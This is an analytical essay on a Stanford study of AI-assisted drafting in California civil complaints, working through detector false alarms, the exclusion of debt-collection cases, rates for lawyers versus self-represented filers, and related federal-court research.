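The argument for including debt complaints would be much stronger if collectors were known to draft them with AI. Some people suspect that they do, but there is little direct evidence.

Worledge and colleagues write that filings may keep rising as debt buyers use AI to file at higher rates. They cite *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* by Shah and Levy (2026), which found that a growing share of federal cases are self-represented. Debt buyers mostly have to sue through lawyers, so they can't have caused that growth. Shah and Levy's study could support the general idea that AI makes formulaic lawsuits cheaper to file, but it is weak support for the claim that debt buyers are already using AI this way.

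Diane Robinson of the National Center for State Courts told Law360 that contract cases were increasing nationally while injury and real estate cases were not, and that she saw nothing in the economy to explain the difference. Many contract cases involve either self-represented litigants or frequent filers such as debt collection agencies, and she said either group could be using generative AI to create complaints.

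Her colleague Jason Tashea is more cautious about such explanations. In MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*, he points out that consumer debt and defaults have risen, which could also bring more people without lawyers into court. Self-represented filings in federal court grew by nearly 13% from 2007 to 2013, around the Great Recession and long before chatbots. Tashea was discussing people without lawyers, but his point applies at least as well to collectors, who have more debts to sue over when defaults rise.

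Tashea's explanation seems more likely for the growth Robinson discussed. The national increase came between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT was new and few law firms had rebuilt their work around it. The cause of the growth since then is less clear.

Collectors' lawyers may still use AI, since the one-third figure that Focal News reports for attorneys' other complaints suggests that lawyers in general have taken it up. But a collections firm has less to gain from a chatbot that drafts complaints, because it can already produce one from a template in seconds.

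AI might be more useful to a debt buyer for tasks other than writing complaints. It could pull dates and balances out of old account records, decide which borrowers are worth suing, or check that a file contains the documents the law requires. Any of these could help the firm file more lawsuits without changing its complaint template. A detector run on the complaints would miss this use of AI, even if it had doubled the number of filings. Including debt cases in the Stanford study would therefore have tested whether collectors write with AI, but not whether AI helps them sue more people.

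The clearest examples of AI in debt cases so far come from the courts. Pew's *Debt Collection Lawsuits Continue to Flood State and Local Courts* (2026) describes court efforts to use AI to review collectors' documents, including the Los Angeles project. In preliminary tests there, people who reviewed files with AI made 53% fewer errors and took 33% less time.

### A check that would help decide

The researchers could test whether the exclusion was necessary by running their detector on debt complaints filed before ChatGPT's release, ideally from the same courts and law firms. Any complaints it flagged would be false alarms. Comparing the flagged share with the share for 2026 would help show whether the 2026 flags are false alarms too.

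| Flagged before ChatGPT | Flagged in 2026 | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Few | Few | Collectors rarely draft with AI, or the detector can't see it when they do |
| Few | Many | Templates have changed, and AI is a plausible reason |
| Many | Many | The detector mistakes boilerplate for AI writing |
| Many | Few | Firms have replaced the templates that caused false alarms |

If the detector flagged many of the old complaints and the researchers could not recalibrate the method for debt cases, leaving those cases out would be a sensible way to protect the estimate. If the detector flagged few, the risk of false alarms would not be a good reason to exclude debt cases.

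If the researchers removed debt-collection cases from every year, Stanford HAI's finding of almost no AI-assisted drafting in 2022 does not show how the detector performs on such cases.

Researchers running the test would need to count templates as well as complaints. Suppose the detector flags none of 1,000 old debt complaints. If all of them were written independently, the true false-alarm rate would almost certainly be below about 0.3%. If they come from five templates, the detector has effectively passed only five tests. Even if it wrongly flagged 45% of all debt templates, it would pass five in a row about 5% of the time, since 0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05. The result might be enough for firms that still use the same five templates, but it would be weak evidence about a new firm or a rewritten template.

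A low false-alarm rate also wouldn't show that the detector can catch AI in this kind of document, since a detector that never flags anything has no false alarms. To test this, the researchers could take the facts from some old debt complaints, have a language model draft new complaints from them, and see whether the detector can tell the two sets apart. If it can't, a low share of flagged debt complaints in 2026 would be very little evidence that few were written with AI.

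The repetition in these complaints makes them awkward for a detector, but it also lets a researcher compare a firm's 2021 complaint with its 2026 complaint and see exactly which sentences changed. If only the names, dates and amounts differ, AI didn't write the template, whatever score the detector gives it. If the firm has rewritten the template, the researcher would know which passages to examine and roughly when they first appeared, and could ask the firm how it wrote them.

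## Which kinds of cases and filers showed AI use?

The study's reported results show much more about who uses AI to draft complaints than about which kinds of lawsuit involve it. In Santa Clara, the researchers flagged AI use in self-represented plaintiffs' complaints more than twice as often as in lawyers'. The headline figure sets apart only one case type, debt collection. It is unclear how AI use compared across employment, injury, contract, housing and civil rights complaints.

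### Results by filer and year

These are the reported Santa Clara results. The overall figures come from Stanford HAI, and those for each type of filer from Focal News.

| Complaints | Year | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| All examined | 2022 | near zero |
| Self-represented plaintiffs | 2024 | 19% |
| Self-represented plaintiffs | 2026 | 72% |
| Attorneys | 2026 | about one-third |
| All examined | 2026 | more than a third |

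KQED's headline, that AI is drafting more lawsuits "especially for people without lawyers", matches Focal News on which group used AI more. The table has no filer rates for 2025, so the rise from 19% to 72% could have happened mostly in one year or steadily over two.

Focal News reports rates of AI use by type of filer only for Santa Clara. The rates in San Francisco and the study's other two courts could be quite different. Even if the rates for lawyers and for self-represented people were each the same in every county, a county where more people sue without a lawyer would have a higher overall rate of AI use.

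The percentages also come without sample sizes, which matter most for the smaller group. If self-represented people filed 40 of 500 sampled complaints, the conventional margin of error on the 72% would be about 14 percentage points either way. With 400 self-represented complaints, it would be about 4 points. Even with only 40, sampling error would be unlikely to explain the gap between 72% and one-third. But a breakdown of those 40 by case type would be unreliable, since some types might contain only two or three complaints.

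### Could false alarms explain the jump?

Detectors may wrongly flag self-represented people's writing more often than lawyers', as Georgetown Law's warning about non-native English speakers suggests. The near-zero result for 2022 doesn't fully rule this out, because it combines all filers.

The 2024 result gives a better limit. Even if every flagged self-represented complaint that year was a false alarm, the false-positive rate was at most about 19%. At that rate, and if the detector caught every AI-assisted complaint, the true share *p* for 2026 would satisfy

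*p* + 0.19 × (1 − *p*) = 0.72,

which gives a *p* of about 65%. So a steady rate of false alarms can't account for much of the 72%. It would have to have risen sharply in two years, and there is no obvious reason why human writing by people without lawyers would have changed that fast.

### New plaintiffs or old ones with a new tool?

The jump may have come from people who would have sued anyway but started drafting with AI, or from people who would not have sued without it.

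By a rough calculation, new plaintiffs could account for the whole change only if self-represented filings had nearly tripled in two years. For every 100 self-represented complaints in 2024, 19 were flagged and 81 were not. If nobody had switched to AI and all the growth came from new plaintiffs who used it, there would still be 81 unflagged complaints in 2026. Unflagged complaints made up 28% of the 2026 total, so that total would have to be about 289.

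That seems unlikely, though ruling it out would require Santa Clara's own count of self-represented complaints. In federal courts, self-represented filings, excluding prisoners' cases, grew by 86% between fiscal years 2022 and 2025, according to *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (2026). If Santa Clara's had grown as much, its unflagged complaints would still have fallen from 81 to about 52. People switching to AI therefore probably account for at least some of the rise, and perhaps most of it.

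Dan Ho told Focal News that many self-represented litigants use generative AI instead of searching the internet or visiting a library. If someone asks a chatbot which claims to bring but writes the complaint in their own words, a detector may find no sign of AI. The 72% figure measures only AI-assisted text, so the share of self-represented plaintiffs who got some help from AI could be higher.

### How the two rates combine

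The earlier formula for the overall share can also be turned around to estimate how much of the pool self-represented people filed. If both rates cover the same pool, and the attorneys' rate is again 33%, that fraction, *w*, is

*w* = (overall share − 0.33) / (0.72 − 0.33).

Self-represented people would have filed about 8% of the pool if the overall share of flagged complaints was 36%, and about 18% if it was 40%. The next table also shows how many flagged complaints would come from lawyers. These figures are all calculated from the reported rates and are not results from the study.

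| Overall share flagged | Self-represented share of the pool | Lawyers' share of flagged complaints |
|---|---|---|
| 34% | 3% | 95% |
| 36% | 8% | 85% |
| 38% | 13% | 76% |
| 40% | 18% | 68% |
| 45% | 31% | 51% |

Lawyers probably filed most of the flagged complaints because they filed far more complaints overall, even though self-represented people had a much higher rate. In a pool of 1,000 complaints with an overall flagged share of 36%, self-represented people would have filed about 77 and lawyers about 923. The researchers would have flagged about 55 of the complaints from self-represented people and 305 of those from lawyers.

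The balance shifts toward self-represented people only if they file more than about 31% of the pool. The overall share would then be above 45%, which the researchers would probably have called "nearly half" rather than "more than a third".

The exact percentages in the middle column are less certain than this conclusion because "about one-third" is a rounded number. If the overall share is 36%, an attorneys' rate of 31% would mean self-represented people made up 12% of the pool, while a rate of 35% would mean they made up only 3%. In both cases, lawyers would have filed at least three-quarters of the flagged complaints.

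The share of self-represented people's complaints showing AI use rose 53 percentage points, from 19% to 72%. That adds only about 4 points to the overall share if they file 8% of complaints, or between 9 and 10 if they file 18%. Lawyers must therefore account for most of the overall rise from near zero in 2022. Their complaints contribute about 30 points of the 36% overall share.

An AI-assisted complaint in Santa Clara more likely comes from a law office than from someone without a lawyer. KQED's headline is right about the rates, but it could easily give readers the opposite impression. A court that gave guidance on AI drafting only to self-represented litigants would miss most of the AI-assisted complaints.

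### How much more do self-represented people really use AI?

The 39-point gap is in flagged complaints, and the gap in actual AI use could be smaller. Lawyers have the skill to rewrite a chatbot's draft and more reason to do so, since their names and licenses are attached to it. Self-represented people may be less sure what to change and leave more of the draft alone. The detector would then miss more AI use by lawyers than by self-represented people.

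With the same invented detection rates as before, 80% assumed in the calibration but only 50% for complaints that lawyers have edited, the lawyers' true rate would be about

0.33 × 0.80 / 0.50 ≈ 53%.

This ignores false alarms. If the 80% figure is right for self-represented people, their rate stays at 72%, and the gap shrinks from 39 points to 19. Lawyers' share of the AI-assisted complaints would be even larger than in the table above.

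Differences in the kinds of case each group files could also distort the comparison. Lawyers may file many eviction complaints on printed forms, which a detector can rarely flag. If these forms made up 30% of lawyers' complaints and the researchers included them, an overall rate of 33% would mean that the detector had flagged about 47% of lawyers' other complaints. Self-represented people use court forms too, so their rate could also need this correction. It would be fairer to compare the two groups within a single case type, such as employment or contract.

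The attorneys' rate also measures the share of complaints written with AI, not the share of attorneys who use it. If ten of a county's 100 lawyers filed 45 complaints each, all with AI, and the other 90 filed ten each without it, a third of the complaints (450 of 1,350) would be AI-assisted, but only a tenth of the lawyers would be using AI. The share of lawyers using AI could also be higher than the rate, if most lawyers used it for only some of their complaints.

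The division between self-represented filers and those with lawyers is also slightly imprecise. California's court rules let a lawyer help draft a civil complaint without disclosing that help, as long as the client files it and appears in the case alone. Some self-represented litigants also get help from court self-help centers or paid document preparers. Court records would list all of these people as self-represented, so a few of the flagged complaints in that group may contain text that a professional wrote with AI.

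### What is left when debt collection is gone?

The civil cover sheet, which has long sorted cases into groups such as those below, gives a good idea of what else is in the examined pool. The last column describes generally who brings these cases in California and is not a result from the study.

| Group | Examples | Typical plaintiff |
|---|---|---|
| Injury and death | Car crashes, medical malpractice, defective products | An injured person or their family |
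| Other wrongs | Fraud, defamation, false arrest, discrimination outside work | An individual or a business |
| Employment | Wrongful firing, unpaid wages | A worker |
| Contract, apart from collections | Broken warranties, insurance disputes, failed business deals | An individual or a business |
| Real property | Ownership disputes, wrongful eviction | An owner or a tenant |
| Unlawful detainer | Evictions | A landlord |
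| Complex cases | Construction defects, antitrust, securities | A company or a large group of people |

The cover sheet also applies to cases that start with a petition, such as a request for a judge to review a government agency's decision. A study of complaints would not include these cases.

The mix of complaints the study examined in each county is unclear. Annual filing counts would show how large each group is in the courts, but the proportions in the study would match only if the researchers examined every complaint outside debt collection or drew a random sample. If they skipped scanned documents or printed forms, for example, the study would include fewer evictions than the court's count would suggest.

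Some natural-sounding case groups, such as housing, would be hard to interpret even with good numbers. Landlords write the complaints in eviction cases, while tenants write them in wrongful eviction suits. A single AI rate for housing cases would mix the two, so it could rise because more tenants were suing, even if neither side had changed how it writes.

Contract cases have a similar problem. Some of the self-represented litigants Diane Robinson described to Law360 are presumably borrowers being sued, who don't write the complaint. With debt collection cases excluded, the remaining contract plaintiffs could be anyone from a software company to a homeowner suing a contractor.

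Plaintiffs choose the case-type labels, so the labels depend partly on who is filing. Under the cover sheet's instructions, a plaintiff with several claims ticks the one box that best fits the main claim. A worker who was fired after complaining about unpaid wages might sue for retaliation, lost pay and breach of contract. An employment lawyer would tick an employment box, but someone filing alone might reasonably choose a contract box or one of the catch-all boxes for "other" complaints. If self-represented people choose the catch-all boxes more often, those categories would show more AI use for a reason largely unrelated to the disputes in them.

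AI could change how a case is classified. A person who asks a chatbot for help with a neighbor's broken promise may end up with a complaint that also alleges fraud and emotional distress. Without the chatbot, they might have filed a plain contract case or gone to small claims court.

### Why would one case type have a higher rate than another?

Even a reliable breakdown by case type would need careful reading, because people sue without lawyers more often in some kinds of case than in others. Injury lawyers usually take their fee from the money they win, so a person with a serious injury and a solvent defendant can often find a lawyer, but a person with a weak or small claim often can't. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* reports that people without lawyers filed 38% of federal civil rights cases and 25% of federal real property cases in fiscal year 2025.

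Differences in who files can produce a gap between case types on their own. Suppose that in two hypothetical case types, lawyers and self-represented people use AI at the Santa Clara rates of 33% and 72%. If self-represented people file 5% of the complaints in the first type and 40% in the second, the researchers would flag about 35% of the first type and 49% of the second. The gap would come entirely from who files, not from features of the disputes such as long stories or complicated law.

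The mix of filers can also hide a real difference. In the next invented example, both lawyers and self-represented people use AI more in type A than in type B.

| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyers' complaints flagged | 45% | 30% |
| Self-represented complaints flagged | 80% | 70% |
| Self-represented share of complaints | 5% | 42% |
| All complaints flagged | 47% | 47% |

The overall rates are the same because type B has many more self-represented plaintiffs. Statisticians adjust for this by calculating what each type's rate would be if both had the same mix of filers. If 10% of plaintiffs in each type were self-represented, the rate would be about 48.5% for type A and 34% for type B.

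A clerk estimating how many AI-assisted complaints will arrive in each category needs the plain 47%. A researcher studying whether certain disputes lend themselves to AI drafting needs the adjusted rates or, better still, the separate rates for lawyers and self-represented people.

The adjustment isn't perfect, because AI may lead some people to represent themselves. A tenant who would once have given up without a lawyer may now feel able to sue alone. If AI has this effect more in some kinds of case than in others, holding the mix of filers constant would remove part of what the researcher wanted to measure. Comparing the number of self-represented complaints of each type before and after ChatGPT's release would help, although rents, layoffs and other factors also affect who sues.

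## How does leaving out debt collection change the figure?

The flagged share of all complaints is a weighted average of the flagged shares for debt-collection complaints and for all other complaints. Leaving out debt cases raises the figure if the researchers would flag them less often than other complaints, and lowers it if more often. The size of the change also depends on how common debt cases are.

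Let *p* be the flagged share of complaints outside debt collection, *d* the share of all complaints that are debt-collection complaints, and *q* the flagged share of those debt complaints. The flagged share of all complaints is then

(1 − *d*) × *p* + *d* × *q*.

The headline figure is *p*, so it describes all complaints only if *d* is very small or *q* is close to *p*.

### A worked example

Suppose a court receives 1,000 complaints in a year and 400 of them are debt-collection cases, so *d* is 40%. Of the other 600, the researchers flag 35%, or 210. These numbers are an illustration, not results from the study. The overall share depends on what a detector would find in the 400 debt complaints:

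- If it flags none of them, the total is 210 of 1,000, or 21%.
- If it flags them at the same 35% rate as the rest, the total is 350, or 35%.
- If it flags all of them, the total is 610, or 61%.

If nothing is known about the debt complaints, the figure for all complaints could be anywhere from 21% to 61%. The width of this range, 40 points, equals the debt share. This is true for any *p*, because the formula multiplies *q* by *d*, and *q* can only vary between 0 and 100%. A court with few debt cases could therefore leave them out and still have a good figure for all its complaints.

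### What would each county's own numbers give?

Neither Stanford HAI's summary nor the news coverage gives the debt share for Santa Clara or San Francisco, or an estimate that includes debt cases. For Santa Clara, *d* and *q* are missing. For San Francisco, *p* is missing too, because the coverage gives only a combined share for the two counties.

The next table therefore uses stand-in values for *d* and keeps *p* at 35% in every row. The last row uses the 63% share calculated earlier from San Diego's 2025 filings.

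| Debt share of all complaints | No debt complaints flagged | Flagged at the same rate | All debt complaints flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 28% | 35% | 48% |
| 40% | 21% | 35% | 61% |
| 63% | 13% | 35% | 76% |

If debt collection made up the same share of civil complaints in Santa Clara as in San Diego, "more than a third" of the examined complaints could be as little as 13% of all complaints. San Diego may be a poor match, though. A clerk could replace this guess with the actual share by counting the debt-collection complaints and all civil complaints in the court's records.

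Those counts would have to cover the same kinds of case as the study. Suppose 200 of the 600 other complaints in the example were evictions, and the researchers had skipped those too because many are on printed forms. The 35% would then apply to only 400 complaints, so 140 would be flagged. If none of the debt or eviction complaints showed signs of AI, the overall share would be 14% rather than 21%. The formula needs a separate term for each category the researchers left out.

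### Where in that range is the true share likely to be?

The extremes are unrealistic, because it is unlikely that no collections firm in the county has ever used AI on a complaint, and almost as unlikely that all of them have.

It helps to ask how high *q* would have to be for "more than a third" to hold for all complaints. With *p* at 35% and *d* at 40%, the answer is

(0.333 − 0.21) / 0.40 ≈ 31%.

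So the researchers would have to flag debt complaints nearly as often as other complaints. If *p* were 40%, they would have to flag about 23% of them. Those rates seem high for documents that firms mostly fill in from templates, so the share for all complaints is probably below a third, though this is an inference from how collectors work and not a finding. If the true *q* were 10%, for example, the overall share would be 25%.

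But *q* could be high in some counties, because a few firms may file most of the debt complaints. If one of five equally busy firms switched to an AI-written template, as in the earlier example, the overall share here would rise by 8 percentage points.

The *q* that a detector would measure also differs from the real rate of AI use. With *d* at 40%, each 10-point error in *q* moves the overall estimate by 4 points. A detector that can't identify AI use in boilerplate would give a *q* near zero even if collectors used AI heavily, so an estimate that included the debt cases would be too low. That estimate would cover every lawsuit, but it could easily be less accurate than one that excluded debt cases.

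### How does the exclusion change who is in the pool?

Companies with lawyers file nearly all debt-collection lawsuits. Leaving those cases out removes many complaints by lawyers but hardly any by self-represented people, so the self-represented share of the remaining complaints rises. If self-represented people file no debt-collection cases, their share of the remaining complaints is their share of all complaints divided by (1 − *d*), where *d* is the fraction of all complaints that are debt-collection cases.

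In another illustration, self-represented people file 60 of a court's 1,000 complaints, and lawyers file the other 940, including all 400 debt cases. Self-represented people file 6% of all complaints but 10% of the 600 that remain when debt cases are excluded. If debt cases made up 63% of complaints and lawyers still filed all of them, excluding them would raise the 6% to about 16%.

Self-represented plaintiffs use AI more often than lawyers do, so their larger share of the cases raises the headline figure slightly. At the reported Santa Clara rates of 72% for self-represented plaintiffs and about 33% for lawyers, about 221 of the 600 complaints, or 37%, would show signs of AI. If collectors' lawyers used AI as often as other lawyers, adding the 400 debt cases back would lower the share to about 35%. If collectors' complaints showed no signs of AI, it would fall to 22%. The figure therefore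 depends more on whether collectors' lawyers draft like other lawyers than on the change in the mix of filers.

The exclusion could have a larger effect on the gap between self-represented plaintiffs and lawyers. In the same example, the researchers flag 178 (33%) of the 540 complaints that lawyers filed outside debt collection. If none of the lawyers' 400 debt complaints showed signs of AI, the rate for all 940 of their complaints would be 19%, while the self-represented rate would stay at 72%. The gap would then be 53 points instead of 39. The published figures may therefore understate the gap between self-represented plaintiffs and lawyers as a whole, though they give the fairer comparison for lawyers who write complaints individually.

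Focal News doesn't mention debt cases in its sentence about attorneys, so the one-third rate could conceivably include them. If lawyers' rate was 33% across all 940 complaints and no debt complaints were flagged, all 310 or so flagged complaints came from the other 540, a rate of 57%. Adding the self-represented plaintiffs would bring the headline figure to about 59%, which is too high to be described as "more than a third". This rough check suggests that either the attorneys' rate leaves out debt cases, or collectors' complaints show signs of AI about as often as other lawyers' complaints do, in which case including them makes little difference.

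For defendants, the exclusion has the opposite effect, because it removes many lawsuits in which the defendant has no lawyer. Stanford University (2026) singles out eviction and debt collection as areas where people without lawyers can lose without really taking part.

### Why can the exclusion make a trend easier to read?

The share of all complaints that is flagged can change even if nobody changes how they write. In the original example, the researchers flag 210 of 1,000 complaints, and none of the 400 debt complaints is among them. Suppose debt filings then grow by 65%, as San Diego's did between 2023 and 2025, to 660, and everything else stays the same. The court receives 1,260 complaints, the researchers still flag 210, and the share falls from 21% to about 17%.

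A reader who saw only those two percentages might conclude that AI drafting was becoming less common. The headline figure would correctly stay at 35%.

When *p* and *q* are constant, the change in the overall share is

(*d*₂ − *d*₁) × (*q* − *p*),

where *d*₁ and *d*₂ are the debt shares in the earlier and later years. Here the debt share rises from 40% to about 52%, and *q* − *p* is −35 points, so the overall share falls by a little over 4 points. Growth in debt cases lowers the overall share if collectors use AI less than other plaintiffs, raises it if they use AI more, and has no effect if the rates are equal.

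Including debt complaints could also hide a real increase in AI use. With 660 debt complaints and none of them flagged, AI use in the other cases could rise from 35% to 44% while the overall share stayed at 21%.

Caseloads can change enough in a year to shift the AI share. Law360 reported that the national count of civil cases rose by 1.2 million in one year. If all the extra cases had been contract lawsuits with no AI text, a hypothetical national AI share of 30% would have fallen to about 27%. Pew still described debt lawsuits as a flood in July 2026, so a study that tracked all cases over the next few years could have the same problem.

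Even with debt collection left out, the mix of cases can still change, because the number of evictions or injury lawsuits can change, as can the proportion of people who sue without a lawyer. At the Santa Clara rates, an increase in self-represented plaintiffs from 8% to 18% of the pool would add about 4 points to the headline figure, even if neither they nor plaintiffs with lawyers used AI more.

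The exclusion also hides any change in collectors' use of AI. If every large collections firm in Santa Clara rewrote its template with AI next year, the headline figure would not change. Publishing *p*, *q* and *d* separately for each year would avoid both problems, because readers could see whether a change came from how people write or from which cases they file. If *q* were too unreliable to publish, readers could still use *p* and *d* to calculate the lowest and highest possible values for all cases.

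### Which short versions of the finding are accurate?

Most people will read this result as a headline or a single sentence, and some common ways of shortening it change its meaning.

| Sentence | Does the study support it? |
|---|---|
| More than a third of the 2026 complaints examined in Santa Clara, which exclude debt collection, show signs of AI-assisted writing | Yes |
| More than a third of this year's civil lawsuits in Santa Clara and San Francisco, other than debt collection, show signs of AI-assisted writing | Yes, as a combined share for the two counties |
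| A third of all lawsuits in Santa Clara show signs of AI | No, because the figure leaves out debt cases |
| A third of court filings show signs of AI | No, because the figure covers only complaints |
| A third of people who sue use AI | No, because the figure is a share of documents |

The claim that a third of all lawsuits show signs of AI could be true only if debt collectors' complaints show them nearly as often as other complaints do. The Focal News headline, "AI Use in Bay Area Civil Lawsuits Surged to Over a Third", comes close to making this claim. The article's first sentence limits the figure to "non-debt" lawsuits, but readers who see only the headline in a search result or on social media would not know that.

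The researchers' own Stanford HAI post has a similar weakness. The first sentence under its heading "A Third of Cases" is about generative AI entering four state courts, so someone skimming could easily take a third to be the average for all four.

"A third of court filings" is further from what the study measured, since a lawsuit can produce many documents after the complaint. The federal study *Pro Se Automation* draws on records of about 4.6 million cases and 46 million docket entries, the lines in a court's log of each case. These figures suggest that complaints are a small part of the paperwork. They don't show that people file ten documents per lawsuit, because some entries record judges' orders and the entries may not cover the same set of cases.

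Even if we know what share of complaints show signs of AI, the share for all filings could fall almost anywhere. Suppose each lawsuit outside debt collection has one complaint and five later filings, and 35% of the complaints show signs of AI. The share for all these filings would be 6% if none of the later ones show signs of AI, and 89% if all of them do.

Cedar News used the headline "More people use AI in court filings, new research from Stanford shows". The headline gives no percentage, and a complaint is a court filing, so it is less misleading than it could be. But it suggests a broader study than the researchers carried out, and it refers to people when the study counted documents.

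KQED avoided the problem by leaving the number out of its headline, "AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers", and giving the figure with its condition in the line underneath. "Drafting" is a little strong, because AI may only have edited the complaints. A headline that needs the number could be "A third of new Santa Clara lawsuits show signs of AI, debt collection aside", which is short enough for most websites.

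### Do people sued over debts use AI to answer?

The study can't show this, because it examined only complaints. Including debt cases wouldn't help, since creditors write those complaints.

There appears to be no published estimate of how often debt defendants use AI to write their answers. Many file no answer. According to Worledge and colleagues, American courts review millions of default judgments each year, and those cases usually have no answer for a detector to score.

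Research in Los Angeles found that defendants respond in 6% of debt cases. At that rate, 1,000 lawsuits would produce about 60 responses. If debt defendants used AI as often as Santa Clara's self-represented plaintiffs, about 43 of the 60 would show signs of it. This is only a rough illustration, because people who sue may be quite different from people who are sued. California also offers a printed form for answering a contract complaint, and a defendant who ticks its boxes on a chatbot's advice may file no prose for a detector to analyze.

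Even at a high rate of use, AI-assisted answers would be few compared with the thousands of complaints that collectors file. They could still matter a great deal to the borrowers who write them, because filing an answer in time normally prevents an automatic loss, and the collector may then have to prove that it owns the debt and has the amount right.

The closest evidence concerns borrowers who sue. Lee (2026), in *A surge of AI-generated lawsuits is causing servicers pain*, reports that attorneys see signs of AI, including invented citations and debunked arguments, in a wave of self-represented lawsuits involving mortgage servicers, the companies that collect payments and manage home loans for lenders. This makes it plausible that people in trouble with a loan turn to chatbots for legal help, but it doesn't show how many do. Lawyers are also most likely to notice AI when it makes mistakes,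 so they could miss its use in a competent complaint.

A homeowner's lawsuit against a mortgage servicer is not a debt-collection case, because the homeowner isn't trying to recover money owed on credit. One filed in Santa Clara could be in the examined pool. The headline figure may therefore include some AI use by people in debt, but only by those who sued first. A borrower who is sued and then makes claims against the collector does so in a cross-complaint, which doesn't open a lawsuit and so presumably wasn't counted.

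AI might also lead more people to respond at all. A court could look for this without an AI detector by counting answers. If the response rate rose from 6% to 9%, chatbots would be one possible reason, but so would legal aid, clearer court papers or a change in who gets sued. Stanford University describes planned trials in Los Angeles that will test redesigned notices, referrals to legal help and AI error checks with tenants facing eviction. Those trials should help show how much such measures increase participation, although tenants at risk of losing their homes may respond differently from people with an unpaid credit card bill.

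Measuring AI use in the answers would take a different sample from the Stanford study's. At a 6% response rate, researchers would have to go through about 6,700 debt cases to find 400 responses, and then set aside the printed forms. They would also need answers from before ChatGPT's release to calibrate the detector, because a method tested on complaints might not work on documents that consist largely of denials.

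## What do studies of federal courts show about case types and standard forms?

Two studies of federal courts help show how AI use varies by case type and how much standard wording changes the share flagged for AI use, neither of which the Stanford results show. However, federal courts hear different disputes and very few ordinary debt-collection cases.

### Where did people without lawyers sue more often?

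Shah and Levy analyzed more than 4.5 million federal civil cases filed since fiscal year 2005. They left out prisoners' cases and mass litigation, such as the thousands of linked lawsuits that can follow a product recall. The self-represented share stayed at about 11% for almost two decades. It was still 11.4% in fiscal year 2023, then rose to 14.5% in 2024 and later to 16.8%.

Nearly all of the increase came from plaintiffs, who write the complaints. Cases in which only the plaintiff had no lawyer averaged 19,705 a year from 2015 to 2022 and reached 39,167 in 2025. Over the same period, cases in which only the defendant had no lawyer fell from 4,650 to 3,896.

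*The New Pro Se* gives the clearest breakdown by case type. It uses about 2.8 million federal filings to compare the share of cases that self-represented plaintiffs filed before and after ChatGPT's release.

| Case type | Change in self-represented share (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Other statutory | +8.3 |
| Civil rights | +7.4 |
| Real property | +7.2 |
| Torts (injuries and other wrongs) | +5.2 |
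| Tax | +4.7 |
| Contract | +3.3 |
| Forfeiture and penalty | +1.1 |
| Labor | +0.6 |
| Intellectual property | +0.1 |
| Social Security | −2.3 |
| Immigration | −3.7 |

These changes are in who sues, not in how many complaints show signs of AI. The order also depends on how one measures growth. The civil rights share rose by about a quarter, from 28.2% to 35.6%, while the "other statutory" share rose by almost three-quarters, from 11.2% to 19.5%.

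Shah and Levy argue that AI should help most where writing the opening document is most of the work. They sorted 86 official case codes into 48 "simple" and 38 "complex" ones. The self-represented share rose sharply in the simple group and barely changed in the complex one.

The labels are a little misleading, because the split depends on how often people represented themselves before ChatGPT, not on what the documents look like. If self-representation rose by the same proportion everywhere, the simple group's share would rise by more percentage points. For example, a 50% increase would raise a 20% share to 30%, but a 4% share only to 6%.

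Other evidence for their explanation doesn't have this problem. About 63% of the simple cases from before ChatGPT fell under codes for which the federal courts publish a standard complaint form for people without lawyers, while none of the complex cases did. The average number of docket entries in the first 180 days also rose from 16.4 to 24.3 in self-represented litigants' simple cases, compared with 19.0 to 19.2 in complex cases.

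Filings in Vermont's federal court show that a case type Shah and Levy's method classes as complex can become formulaic. Self-represented cases there rose from about 45 a year to 1,121 in fiscal year 2024, mostly because immigrants asked the court to order a decision on their delayed applications. They were following instructions that other applicants had shared online. One Reddit guide described drafting the petition with Microsoft Copilot and paying a freelance lawyer $150 to review it.

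This is consistent with the immigration decline in the table, because the self-represented share can fall while the number of self-represented cases rises if lawyers' filings grow faster.

### Who sues whom in a "consumer credit" case?

Shah and Levy list consumer credit among the case types in which self-representation grew. These are probably cases in which consumers sue companies, rather than debt collection cases, in which companies sue consumers. Shah and Levy don't define the category, so this is an inference from which cases federal courts can hear.

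Federal courts generally hear civil cases that arise under federal law, or in which the parties come from different states and more than $75,000 is at stake. A bank's lawsuit over an $8,000 credit card balance normally meets neither condition, because it is a small contract claim under state law. But federal statutes let consumers sue credit bureaus over false reports and debt collectors over abusive practices. The growth in plaintiffs without lawyers is also consistent with federal courts hearing few collection suits, because professional collectors nearly always have lawyers.

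Federal courts do hear some creditors' cases. The clearest category is the recovery of defaulted student loans, which accounts for 3,522 of the roughly 1.4 million cases that Shah and Levy list for fiscal years 2015 to 2022, or about 0.25%. Consumer credit accounts for about 80,000. (Their paper describes these counts as annual averages, but 1.4 million is several times what federal courts receive in a year, so they must be totals for the whole period.)

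Consumer credit was also a borderline member of the simple group, so it is a weak example of a case type that people already found easy to handle alone. Before ChatGPT, only 9.2% of consumer credit cases involved someone without a lawyer, the lowest rate of the 48 simple codes.

If the inference is right, the federal growth in consumer credit cases is not evidence that debt collectors draft with AI. It may even mean that AI makes it easier to sue them. Stanford's debt-collection exclusion would not apply to a lawsuit against a debt collector in Santa Clara, just as it would not apply to a homeowner's lawsuit against a mortgage servicer.

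### Where does the 18% come from?

Shah and Levy also tested complaints for AI text. They took 1,600 complaints, 200 from each calendar year from 2019 to 2026, from the RECAP archive on the website CourtListener. The archive holds copies of federal court documents that a browser extension uploads automatically when its users open them.

For each complaint, the researchers picked a random day and then a random civil case from that day. They kept the first document in the case if its description included "complaint" or "petition" and it had at least 500 characters of readable text. The sample includes complaints by both lawyers and self-represented plaintiffs. The researchers removed the header that the court's computer system adds, ran each complaint through the AI detector Pangram, and flagged it if Pangram gave any positive probability of AI text.

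| Year | Flagged, of 200 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 2019–2022 | 1 of 800 in total | 0.1% |
| 2023 | 2 | 1.0% |
| 2024 | 7 | 3.5% |
| 2025 | 21 | 10.5% |
| Early 2026 | 36 | 18.0% |

With only 200 complaints a year, chance alone means the true 2026 figure could be anywhere from roughly 13% to 24%. The upward trend is much more certain than the exact level.

The archive isn't a random sample of federal cases either. Its contributors are disproportionately attorneys, journalists and legal researchers, so it contains too few complaints by people without lawyers. If those people use AI more than lawyers do, as they do in Santa Clara, 18% is too low an estimate for federal complaints as a whole. Shah and Levy make this point and call their results a lower bound.

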